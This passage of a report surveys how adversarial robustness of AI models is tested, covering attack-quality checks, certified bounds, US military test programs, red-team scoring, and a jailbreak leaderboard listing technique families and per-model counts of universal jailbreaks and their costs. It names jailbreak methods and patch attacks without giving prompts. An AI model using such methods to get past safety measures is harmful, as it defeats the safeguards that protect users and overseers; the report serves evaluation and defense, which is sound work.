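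The test also has to be hard enough, so a tester tries a few hundred random changes on each modified model and compares their success rate with the attack's. If random guessing does nearly as well, passing the test doesn't show that the attack is good. The tester can make the test harder by adding more "inside" versions or by moving the boundary between the two classes closer to the planted example. If the test becomes too hard, even a good attack will fail. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds. A designer could ease the test too far to get a weak attack through, so the score needs to be reported with the success rate of random guessing.

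If a defense uses a detector, the attack needs two tests. In the first, the planted example escapes the detector, and the attack has to find an example that also escapes it. An attack that ignores the detector might pass by luck, because the detector may rarely flag images of this kind. In the second, the attack has to find an example that the detector does flag. An attack that passes both tests probably takes the detector into account.

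Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defenses, all of which turned out to be flawed, and it flagged 11. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11. The remaining two had no known break, so the low scores pointed to new faults:

- The attack on a defense by Sarkar and coauthors scored 4%. Its code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After correcting this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, Zimmermann and colleagues got a perfect score, and the defense's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.
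- The attack on a detector by Yang and coauthors scored 26% on the ordinary test and 63% on the reversed one, because it targeted only the classifier. A tailored attack scored 99% and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The two misses had different causes. EMPIR's designers had a working attack but gave it the model's own prediction instead of the correct label. When that prediction was already wrong, the attack sometimes changed it to the correct one. The test can't detect this mistake because the modified model always classifies the original image correctly. For the defense trained with feature scattering, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

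Four of the later attacks that broke these defenses, including two that are parts of AutoAttack, also failed the test. They had still refuted the designers' claims. Their low test scores suggest only that a better attack could reduce accuracy further.

A pass shows that the attack can search through the defended network's features and find a planted example, but the real adversarial examples may be harder to find. The test also replaces the network's last layer, which some defenses rely on. AutoAttack, for example, optimizes for the wrong goal against DUCAT's dummy classes, but it might well pass the test on a modified model with two ordinary classes. A tester would have to rebuild the dummy classes in the modified model to catch the problem. Zimmermann and colleagues likewise advise designers of unusual defenses to develop their own versions of the test.

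### Proving a lower bound

A certified lower bound comes from proofs instead of attacks. A tester can prove that an answer can't change by tracking the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose a neuron computes $2a-b$, and the allowed changes let $a$ vary between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must then lie between 0.5 and 1.1. This method, called interval bound propagation, repeats the calculation layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the answer can't change.

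The ranges are usually wider than necessary because the method assumes that all neurons can reach their worst values at the same time. The error grows with each layer, so designers train networks to keep the ranges narrow. Verification programs can narrow them further by splitting the problem into many smaller ones, but in the worst case the time this takes grows exponentially.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of proof that takes much less computation. It works for networks built so that their outputs can't change by more than $L$ times the size of the change to the input. Size here means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the top class leads the next one by $m$, no change smaller than $m/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$ can alter the answer. With $L=1$ and a lead of 0.7, the answer is safe up to a distance of about 0.5, and the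 calculation takes only one run of the network.

Randomized smoothing works with any network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of the image, classify each copy and answer with the most common class. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ a lower bound on the probability of the most common class, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other class. The answer then stays the same for every change smaller than

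$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28. Say color values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the network labels at least 90% of the noisy copies "cat". At most 10% can then belong to any other class, and

$$R=\frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28+1.28)=0.64.$$

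The proof is based on the worst network that would give these percentages. A change of size 0.3 could lower the share of "cat" answers from 90% to about 75%, which is still a majority. A change of size 0.64 could lower it to 50%, and another class might win.

Within a distance of 0.64, an attacker can change a single color value by 163 of the 255 levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by about 3 levels each. Changing every value by 8 levels gives a distance of 1.74. To cover every change within the 8/255 limit with the same noise, the network would have to label about 99.97% of the noisy copies correctly. Certified figures for Euclidean distance are therefore hard to compare with AutoAttack scores at 8/255.

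Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate $p_A$ from 100,000 noisy copies and accept a 0.1% risk that the certificate for an image is wrong. Even if all the copies get the same label, a sample of this size can't certify a distance of more than about 3.8 times $\sigma$, or 1.9 in the example. In 2019, certification took 15 seconds per image for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. The certificate applies only to the majority vote, and the underlying network may be easy to fool.

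All these proofs establish that an answer is stable, but Brau and colleagues stress that a stable answer can be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images for which the model's answer is both proven stable and correct. Carlini and colleagues add that a proof for the test images doesn't cover new images. A system can compute a certificate for each new image, but it can't tell whether the certified answer is right without the correct label.

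### How wide is the gap?

The robust accuracy of the MNIST model with a proved lower bound of 93.32% is known almost exactly. The proof shows that the model classifies 9,332 of the 10,000 test images correctly under every allowed change. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so the model fails on 604 images, including those it got wrong before any attack. That leaves only 64 images undecided. The limit on changes is generous, at 0.3 of the full range for each pixel, or about 77 levels. The proof alone could not have ruled out the 96.38% robust accuracy that the designers had reported, because it gives only a lower bound.

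In June 2026, Melis and colleagues reported figures for harder tasks, including TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures. They compared networks trained to make robustness proofs possible with adversarially trained networks of the same design.

| Dataset and limit | Trained for proofs: proved | Trained for proofs: AutoAttack | Adversarially trained: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
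| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.98% | 94.64% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.08% | 68.39% | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.84% | 36.69% | 41.99% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.19% | 31.14% | 33.16% |

For the networks trained for proofs, the gap is between 0.7 and 3.3 points. For the adversarially trained ones, Melis and colleagues put the proved share at about zero, so nearly the whole AutoAttack score is unproved. They base this estimate on the first ten images, because the verification program could not prove any of them within 1,000 seconds. With so few images, a true share of up to about a quarter would also fit the result.

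Much of the small gap comes from accepting a less accurate model. At the 8/255 limit, the CIFAR-10 network trained for proofs classifies 53.69% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 73.55% for the adversarially trained one. The highest proved figure that Melis and colleagues list for this limit is 40.39%, from SortNet, a network designed to make proofs easier. The leader of the RobustBench ranking scores 73.71% under attack. These are different networks, so the 33-point difference doesn't measure the uncertainty about either one. Without a useful proof for the leader, a tester can say only that its robust accuracy is at most 73.71%, and has to judge from the quality of the attacks how close the true value is to that figure.

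Randomized smoothing has also improved since 2019, but the certified distances remain small. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5. A distance of 1.5, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel image, changes each color value by about one level. The same method correctly classifies 85.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 72.3% of unaltered ImageNet ones.

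Brau and colleagues know of no certificates for transformers, the networks behind large language models, at distances comparable to those for older, convolutional image networks. A transformer's attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so there is no fixed limit on how fast the output can change. Testers of language models therefore have to rely on checks of the attack, some of which also need care. Skilled people routinely outperform gradient attacks on text, so a comparison of white-box and black-box attacks will often indicate masked gradients, whether or not the defense has them.

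## What do military test programs require, and what do their tools measure?

A military program bases decisions on robustness figures, so it needs a test that a second team can repeat. Suppose two companies offer software that recognizes vehicles from a drone. To compare the products fairly, testers must use the same images, limits, attacks and attack budget for both models. Otherwise one model may score higher only because the attacks on it were weaker. The contract may also set a minimum score for the delivered software. If the software falls short, the company can dispute the result, and the program office has to show how it got the figure and reproduce it.

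Developers often retrain AI models, and each new version may be less robust than the last, so testing needs to be routine. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a set of slides from the US defense department's digital and AI office (CDAO), recommends making tests part of the software that manages models. The software can then run a stored test plan automatically on every version and record which version produced each result. An auditor can check that record years later.

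A repeatable test can still be wrong. On a model that rounds its inputs, for example, PGD fails however often the testers rerun it.

### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing checks whether a system's parts meet their specifications while engineers are still building it, and finds faults early, when they cost less to fix. In operational testing, typical users try the system under realistic conditions to find out whether it can do its job in the field. The US also requires live fire testing for some systems, which examines how well a system survives enemy attack and how well its weapons work, and for AI includes attacks on the software.

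AutoAttack fits best in developmental testing because it needs a standalone classifier, the classifier's parameters and labeled pictures. An operational tester instead sees a vehicle slow down or a drone miss its target and has to work out whether the AI model was responsible.

### What the US rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It lists robustness against adversarial inputs among the qualities to measure, along with accuracy. Live fire testing "must" include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction. Evasion covers adversarial examples, and data poisoning means tampering with the data that developers use to train or test a model. For operational and live fire tests of the AI model itself, the manual says only that they "may include" its performance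 under adversarial attack.

The manual doesn't specify a standard suite or explicitly require tailored attacks or a red team (testers who play the enemy). It also sets no attack budget or passing score for robustness. One tester might run a one-step gradient attack and another might spend six months on a tailored attack, and both could report that they had tested evasion. Each program has to settle these details in its own test plan, using a risk assessment.

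Some of the manual's terms are also unclear. The glossary defines "extraction" as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, which could describe an ordinary use of AI. Security researchers usually use the word to mean stealing a model or its training data by querying the model. The manual's examples of advanced test methods include fuzz testing, which feeds a system random and unexpected inputs. Fuzz testing can expose crashes and careless programming, but it can't replace a deliberate attack.

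The Department of Defense tells test organizations to seek contract terms that give them access to the model's architecture, trained parameters and training data. This white-box access would help a tester tailor an attack. The department also requires a separate set of test data that the developer never sees. This stops the developer from training on the test, but it doesn't reveal masked gradients. If masked gradients keep an attack from finding adversarial examples on public images, the attack will probably fail on secret ones too.

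The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore does not cover prompt injection against language-model agents.

Manuals set out what a program must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a defense information center. The main guidance for developmental testing is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The department followed it in September with a guidebook for autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025). The CSIAC slides still listed a formal policy on developmental testing as a future document. The department, which now also uses the name Department of War, has since issued a manual on cyber developmental testing,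 as Jamison (2026) reports in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*. The responsible Department of Defense office describes the methods and tools for testing AI as "still emerging" on its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*.

NIST's attack taxonomy gives testers common names for attacks, but names alone don't tell them how hard to attack or when to stop.

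Even a much stricter rule could not make testing complete. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, concludes that the service can't test for every possible cyber breach of an AI model. It calls strong cyber defense the first line of defense against many, probably most, adversarial attacks and recommends further layers. Cyber defense can keep an attacker from stealing a model or altering a digital image, but it can't stop someone from putting a printed pattern on a truck roof, where a drone's camera will pick it up.

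### GARD: published attacks and a shared testbed

*Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) is a call for proposals from DARPA, the defense department's research agency, for a four-year program to develop defenses and a common way to test them. Under its rules, a company that built defenses could not also build the testbed, and a government evaluator designed the test scenarios and ran the main evaluations, so companies did not judge their own defenses.

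GARD used only published attacks, and DARPA barred the participating teams from developing new ones. The testbed's builders could add attacks as they appeared in the literature and adapt them to a scenario. This allowed some tailoring, since many of the attacks that broke the 13 defenses studied by Tramèr and colleagues reused known parts. But testing a defense with a new design may require an attack with a new goal, and under these rules the testers might have had to wait for someone outside the program to publish one.

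DARPA planned to score defenses with two ratios. Let $N$ be the accuracy of an undefended model without an attack, and $P$ its accuracy under attack. Let $M$ be the accuracy under attack with the new defense, and $B$ the accuracy under attack with an existing defense, such as the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Then

$$\mathrm{DFOM}=\frac{M-P}{N-P},\qquad \mathrm{DIBD}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}.$$

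DFOM, the Defense Figure of Merit, is the share of the lost accuracy that a defense recovers. DIBD divides the accuracy recovered by the new defense by the accuracy recovered by the existing one. Suppose an attack lowers accuracy from 90% to 10%, the existing defense raises it to 30%, and the new defense raises it to 70%. The new defense's DFOM is then 60/80, or 0.75, and its DIBD is 60/20, or 3. If a tailored attack later cuts the new defense's accuracy to 20%, its DFOM falls to 0.125 and its DIBD to 0.5, so it is worse than the existing defense.

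The accuracy of these ratios therefore depends on how strong the attack on the new defense is. Masked gradients make $M$ too high without affecting $P$, so a worthless defense can get a nearly perfect DFOM. The call warns that weak attacks can distort a related measure, the difference between $N$ and $M$, but doesn't give this warning for DFOM.

The last phase set an ambitious target for images, a DFOM above 0.95. For comparison, suppose an undefended CIFAR-10 network has 95% accuracy, which drops to 0% under attack. RobustBench's leading model, which has 73.71% accuracy under attack, would then have a DFOM of about 0.78, although GARD's tests used different images and attacks.

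### What Armory measures

Armory is the testbed that came out of GARD. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, describes it as a tool for "repeatable, scalable, and robust evaluations". It uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of published attacks and defenses. According to DARPA (2021), testers can also alter Armory's scenarios to see whether a defense gives repeatable results across a range of attacks.

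The scenarios described in Armory's *Scenarios* documentation are much closer to military tasks than CIFAR-10 is, although DARPA had ruled out military systems and datasets. They include overhead photographs, satellite images, video, speech, and radar combined with optical images. The table shows results for several scenarios, with no defense and with a simple defense that compresses the picture or video. Mean average precision, scored from 0 to 1, is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and makes fewer false detections. Overlap, also from 0 to 1, measures how well the tracker's box matches the person's true position.

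| Scenario | Attack | Measure | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, with compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead photos | one faint pattern for all images | accuracy | 93% | 6% | 40% |
| Overhead photos | one patch for all images | accuracy | 93% | 23% | 21% |
| Video clips of actions | changes of about one color level | accuracy | 92% | 0% | 81% |
| Video clips of actions | patch on 10% of the picture | accuracy | 92% | 2% | 1% |
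| Radar and optical images | patch on 5% of one sensor's image | accuracy | 58.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Objects in satellite images | patch of 100 by 100 pixels | mean average precision | 0.284 | 0.076 | 0.092 |
| People in simulated video | one patch kept throughout the video | overlap | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

On the video clips, compression appears to work very well against tiny changes but not at all against a patch, so a tester who ran only one of these attacks would misjudge the defense. The 40% for overhead photos is also unreliable, because it comes from a transfer attack on the undefended model. On the satellite images, compression raised the score by 0.016 under attack but lowered it by 0.052 without one.

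For most scenarios, the documentation says that adaptive attacks "will be performed". APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches, is an exception. Tests with it are easy to repeat because every model gets the same photographs, but nobody tailored the patches to a new defense.

The only defenses Armory gives results for are simple methods such as compression. It gives none for the defenses that GARD's teams developed, so its figures don't show how those performed against tailored attacks. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* lists GARD's tools (the testbed, ART, a benchmark dataset and training materials) as available to other researchers. According to a notice that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the original version of Armory is now only for GARD participants, and other users should install its successor, *Armory-library*.

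ART also appears in CDAO's 2024 tool list. CDAO runs JATIC, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, which provides test software for defense programs. One JATIC tool, HEART, extends ART for test teams. These libraries make standard attacks easy to repeat, and a skilled tester can build a tailored attack from their parts.

### What AutoAttack leaves out of a fielded system

Printed patches and tape on road signs both exceed the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, so even a perfect AutoAttack score would be little evidence that a model resists patches.

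A patch on a vehicle also has to work from many positions. The attacker can't calculate a new one for each camera image, so the usual method is to look for a single pattern $p$ that works well on average:

$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x,p)),y)\big].$$

Here $t$ places the pattern in the scene $x$ at a random distance and angle, under random lighting. The attack averages over these views in the same way that EOT averages over randomness in the defense. It may still fail outdoors if the simulated views differ too much from real ones.

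Tests with real patches have their own problems. For *PAD* (2024), a paper on a patch defense, researchers printed nine patches and filmed people holding them in five places. Lighting, distance and angle greatly affected how well the patches worked, so the researchers selected 1,100 photographs in which they worked relatively well. This selection is sensible for testing a defense, but the photographs can't be used to estimate how often a printed patch would work in the field.

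*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) points out that GARD's seventh evaluation only inserted patches into finished images. For that paper, researchers placed the patch inside the driving simulator, where the weather and nearby objects change how it looks to the camera. Tests with simulated patches are easier to repeat than tests with printed ones and more realistic than tests with inserted ones, but their accuracy depends on the simulator.

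Object detectors are harder to test than classifiers, which give one answer per image. A detector can miss an object, mislabel it or report one that isn't there. In one of Armory's simulated driving tests, a small patch raised the number of false objects from 0.8 to 7.6 per image, but the share of real objects missed rose only from 37% to 40%. The attack would look like a failure if only missed objects were counted, yet false detections could make a vehicle stop for pedestrians who aren't there. The test used only ten images, so the exact numbers mean little.

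*ARMOR* (2026) describes a defense for detecting cars from the air, and tests it and other defenses with patches tailored to each one. It also uses random patches to measure how much harm a patch does just by covering part of the picture. In the published examples, ARMOR detected cars with an average confidence of 0.62 under the tailored attack, while the other defenses fell below the usual threshold of 0.50. This is a better test than replaying old patches, but it used 63 test images from a single street, and the designers ran the attacks on their own defense.

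With video, a mistake in one frame may not matter. Suppose a patch makes a detector miss a truck in 60% of frames, and the system raises an alarm if it detects the truck at least once in ten frames. If the misses were independent, the system would miss the truck only 0.6% of the time ($0.6^{10}$). But the patch stays on the truck, so the misses will probably cluster in consecutive frames, and the real figure could be as high as 60%. It can only be measured by testing on whole video sequences.

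Adding a second sensor doesn't guarantee protection against an attack, since much depends on how the model combines the two. In Armory's test with radar and optical images, a patch covering 5% of either sensor's image made the classifier wrong on all 1,000 test images. In a simulated driving system that combined color images with depth measurements, a small patch in the color image lowered mean average precision only from 0.51 to 0.48. However, the tests differ in many ways, and the driving test again had only ten images.

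### SABER: red teams in the field

DARPA's SABER program addresses this mismatch between laboratory tests and fielded systems. According to its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), most earlier research assumed that attackers had full control of the model's input and direct access to its parameters. In the field, attackers would first have to gain that access, and then deal with glare, weather and moving cameras.

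DARPA therefore describes the laboratory results as a "large upper bound" on what attacks can do in practice. That is reasonable for an attack that needs perfect control of every pixel, but not for a system as a whole, because a laboratory test may have used a weak attack or left out a route that a real enemy would take. Program manager Nathaniel Bastian said in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testing had been "overly focused on the model". An enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the training data or the links between components.

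SABER was also a response to the lack of an established procedure for red-teaming AI. Bastian's (2025) slides for possible contractors, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, list six established phases of military cybersecurity testing. Testers work with the developers to find weaknesses in some phases and play the enemy in others. According to the slides, AI security had no such red-teaming phases in March 2025. The manual that requires evasion tests had been in force for three months by then, so the department had made the tests compulsory before it had an established way to run them.

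The program has two nine-month exercises. The red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle in one and to make drones fail their missions in the other. Each exercise has four experiments of about a week each. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment and adds new ones in the other three. It may combine printed patches with computer intrusion and electronic warfare, which uses radio waves or other energy to disrupt sensors. An attack counts only if it works through the AI. For example, the red team may steal the model's parameters to design a better patch, but it may not take direct control of the steering.

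Much of this is tailored attacking, because the team studies a particular system and develops attacks on it between experiments. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the experiments will include several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box". DARPA sets no limit on computation but counts the computing resources the team uses. Asked how much weight novel attacks would get compared with repeatable ones, DARPA replied that novelty was "a heavy focus" and that repeatability would be important too. The program is also meant to produce a toolkit that later red teams can reuse.

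SABER's score measures the red team rather than the system it attacks:

$$\mathrm{ARTE}=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}.$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the weights $\theta$ add up to 1. Suppose an attack halves a vehicle's average speed, so $P$ is 0.5, while $T$ is 0.4 and $C$ is 0.3. With a weight of one half for performance and a quarter each for time and cost, the score is 1/0.425, or about 2.35. If the team later prepares the same attack faster and more cheaply, with $T$ at 0.2 and $C$ at 0.1, the score rises by 31% to about 3.08, although the vehicle's vulnerability has not changed.

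DARPA wants the score to rise by 40% over each exercise. This is a sensible goal for a program that trains attackers, since a cheap, fast attack is a greater threat than a slow, expensive one. But a buyer comparing two vehicles would need the performance figures themselves, from red teams with the same skills and budget. Bastian's slides propose the inverse of the score as a proxy for security risk. But the inverse falls as attacks improve, so a low value would have to mean a high risk.

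The award notice for BAE Systems' contract, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), is dated February 1, 2026. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the program's 24 months began with the BAE contract, the ground vehicle exercise should run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. No results seem to be public yet. Some of the work is classified as secret, and contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish, so outsiders may never learn which attacks worked.

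## How can tailored attacks be made part of a repeatable test?

Testers can make a test repeatable, even if the attack changes every time, by fixing what the attackers know, how long they have, what they must record and how the result is judged. Computer security has long had such a procedure in the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying products such as smartcards and operating systems. A laboratory evaluates the product, and a certification body checks the laboratory's work.

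### Scoring the effort behind an attack

The vulnerability analysis part of the Common Criteria (AVA_VAN) requires evaluators to look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. It has five levels. At the first two, evaluators need to know only about widely reported flaws. From the third level up, they must also search conference papers and theses. At the top two, they also plan the search in advance and go through all the design documents.

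Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) doesn't prescribe particular attacks. It says evaluators at the third level may be unable to describe their steps beforehand, because each finding affects what they try next. But they have to document what they did so that someone else can retrace it. A second evaluation should reach the same conclusion, even if it takes different steps.

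If an attack works, the evaluators score the effort it took.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | layperson 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
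| Equipment | standard 0, specialized 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made kinds 9 |

A product fails at every level if a successful attack scores 9 points or less, at the third level and above if the attack scores 10 to 13, at the fourth and fifth if it scores 14 to 19, and only at the fifth if it scores 20 to 24. An attack that scores 25 or more doesn't count against the product.

The methodology gives the example of a login number with four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and sequences such as 3456 are banned. If a user picks only four digits, there are $10\times 9\times 8\times 7-14=5{,}026$ possible numbers. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses but resets the count after five minutes, so an attacker can try five numbers every five minutes. Finding the right one takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours, which scores 1 point for time. The attacker needs no expertise,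 inside knowledge or special equipment, so the total is 1 and the product fails at every level.

Even this official example departs slightly from the table in two ways, though neither changes the verdict. It describes access as "easy", which should add a point, and it places a score of 1 below the lowest band, although that band starts at 0.

According to the methodology itself, its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for other technologies. *Experimental vulnerability analysis of QKD based on attack ratings* (2020) adapted them to quantum key distribution, a way of exchanging encryption keys with light. In a 2026 presentation, the industry body GlobalPlatform also described different rating tables and asked how to examine large amounts of code in limited time.

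The table would also need adjusting for AI models. It adds up to 11 points if an attacker needs closely guarded information, so a product can score better just because its design is secret. This conflicts with Kerckhoffs' principle, which is the basis for Carlini and colleagues' advice to test with full knowledge of the model. A testing program that uses the table for AI could give its testers full access and report the knowledge points separately.

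*Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, adds an attack budget, which it estimates at about three person-months of testing for a new chip at the highest level. A laboratory may deviate from this but has to explain why. The guidance also gives separate points for finding an attack and for repeating it from written instructions, then adds them up. Once a new technique has been around for long enough, the effort of inventing it no longer earns points. The certification body decides when that happens and has the final word if the developer and the laboratory disagree about a score.

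### Do evaluators reach the same conclusions?

Practitioners doubt that tailored attacks can be made part of a repeatable test. In interviews for *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), people who worked with the Common Criteria reported that evaluators' judgments varied widely, especially on complex systems. If laboratories differ, a company can choose a lenient one. The interviewees mentioned fixed sets of basic tests, regular workshops and training as remedies. One respondent to the survey *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022) complained of inconsistency and of rules that changed during an evaluation.

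CVSS, a related scoring system that security teams use to rate the severity of software flaws, has been studied more directly. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) asked evaluators to rate several common types of flaw. The evaluators didn't rate any of these types consistently, and in a follow-up people disagreed with their own earlier ratings. CVSS measures something else, so these results don't give an error rate for the Common Criteria, but they are a good reason to expect that a points table alone won't make evaluators agree.

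Consistent evaluators can also all miss the same flaw. *SoK* (2026), a critique of Common Criteria evaluations, gives the example of ROCA, a weakness in how some chips generated encryption keys. The chips had been certified as resistant to highly capable attackers. *SoK* argues that a standard can specify vulnerability analysis only as a process of searching, forming hypotheses and testing them, and that real attackers aren't bound by evaluators' limits on time and sources.

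### Putting a price on a jailbreak

Testers can also report what an attack costs instead of a pass or fail. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that does this for language models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the leaderboard compared four leading models under identical conditions.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, such as role-play, encoded text and invented examples of the model complying earlier, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program put together 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. They wanted to find universal jailbreaks, which work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or hacking. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain.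 Attacks that worked on at least half of these went on to 24 new requests and then to the full set of 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

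The $58 and $278 figures are the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who stops at the first success. This attacker tries each candidate on eight of the 103 requests, then on the other 95 only if it looks promising. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 5% of candidates pass the first trial, and one candidate in 50 is universal. The attacker then makes $8+0.05\times 95=12.75$ attempts per candidate on average and tries about 50 candidates, which costs about $64 in total. The full formula also raises the estimate if the working jailbreaks are close copies of one another.

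The dollar figures depend heavily on how they are calculated. For hacking requests on Grok 4.5, the launch announcement gives $24. The estimate for the attacker who stops at the first success is $206, and it rises to $954 if the attacker skips the short trial. All of these figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The order of the models stays the same across these methods, so the leaderboard is more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

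The zeros are harder to interpret. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations would. That bound doesn't cover attacks built from other techniques. Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to the model's responses because running them at this scale would have cost too much, though they note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. The leaderboard is therefore a large standard suite with prices attached, not a tailored test. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk on FAR.AI's website, says their team had broken every model it had tried.

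Automated scoring adds to the uncertainty. When people checked 600 responses, they found that the scoring software had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. At that rate, a jailbreak that works on 80% of requests would score about 61% and fall short of the 75% threshold. People found no successful jailbreaks of the Claude and GPT models in this check, so the software's miss rate on models like these is unknown. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) recommends that papers publish such error rates, correct their success rates for false alarms and test whether an attacker can fool the scoring software.

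The conditions also differed slightly between models. Gemini could write at most 8,192 tokens per answer, while the two strongest models could write up to 128,000 and ran the first round at a lower reasoning setting than the others. These differences are too small to explain a gap between hundreds of jailbreaks and none.

### A layered test: an invented example

The following example combines these ideas with the attacks and checks for image classifiers. The product and all its results are invented.

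A defense ministry wants to buy software that labels vehicles in drone photographs. The developer has trained the network on adversarial examples and added a step that cleans each picture first. The contract covers changes of up to 8/255 per color value, and a separate test covers printed patches. The software must keep at least 45% robust accuracy on 1,000 pictures that the developer has never seen. Only attacks that score below 25 points count, as at the highest Common Criteria level.

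**Entry gate.** The testers run AutoAttack on the complete software, including the cleaning step. The software still labels 500 of the 1,000 pictures correctly, so it passes with 50%. If it had labeled fewer than 450 correctly, the test would have ended here, having used some computing time.

Some testers might want to run a screen that takes even less compute before this one. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes software that looks for signs of masked gradients before it runs any compute-heavy attacks. The software's alarms are reportedly right 92% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how many masked models it misses, so a tester shouldn't skip the later layers when there is no alarm.

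**Checks on the attack.** Even with no limit on how much it can change a picture, the attack fails on six of 100 pictures. It also finds only 80% of the adversarial examples that the testers plant in the network, below the 95% that Zimmermann and colleagues require. The 50% figure is therefore probably too high.

For the tailored attack, an independent team gets three person-months, 2,000 hours on graphics processors, and all the code and parameters. It may use any tools, including agents that write attacks, and receives the same fee whether or not it succeeds. The team finds that the cleaning step distorts the gradient and uses BPDA to get around this. The attack then fails on only 310 pictures.

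The attack took one expert (6 points) three weeks (4). It required confidential parameters (7) and a large computing cluster (4), but access to a copy of the software was unlimited (0). The total is 21, so the attack counts and the software fails. If the developer had published the parameters, the score would have been 14, although the software would have been no easier to fool.

The team hands over every altered picture that fooled the software, along with the attack program, its settings and the exact version of the software. Two months later, the developer submits a repaired version. The old pictures now fool it only 2% of the time, but when the testers rerun the attack program, it computes new pictures that reduce accuracy to 34%. The repair stopped the stored pictures without fixing the weakness, and the testers found this out in a day, without a new team.

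The developer then removes the cleaning step and retrains the network. AutoAttack reduces accuracy to 48%, the checks reveal no problems, and a new tailored attack reduces accuracy to 47%.

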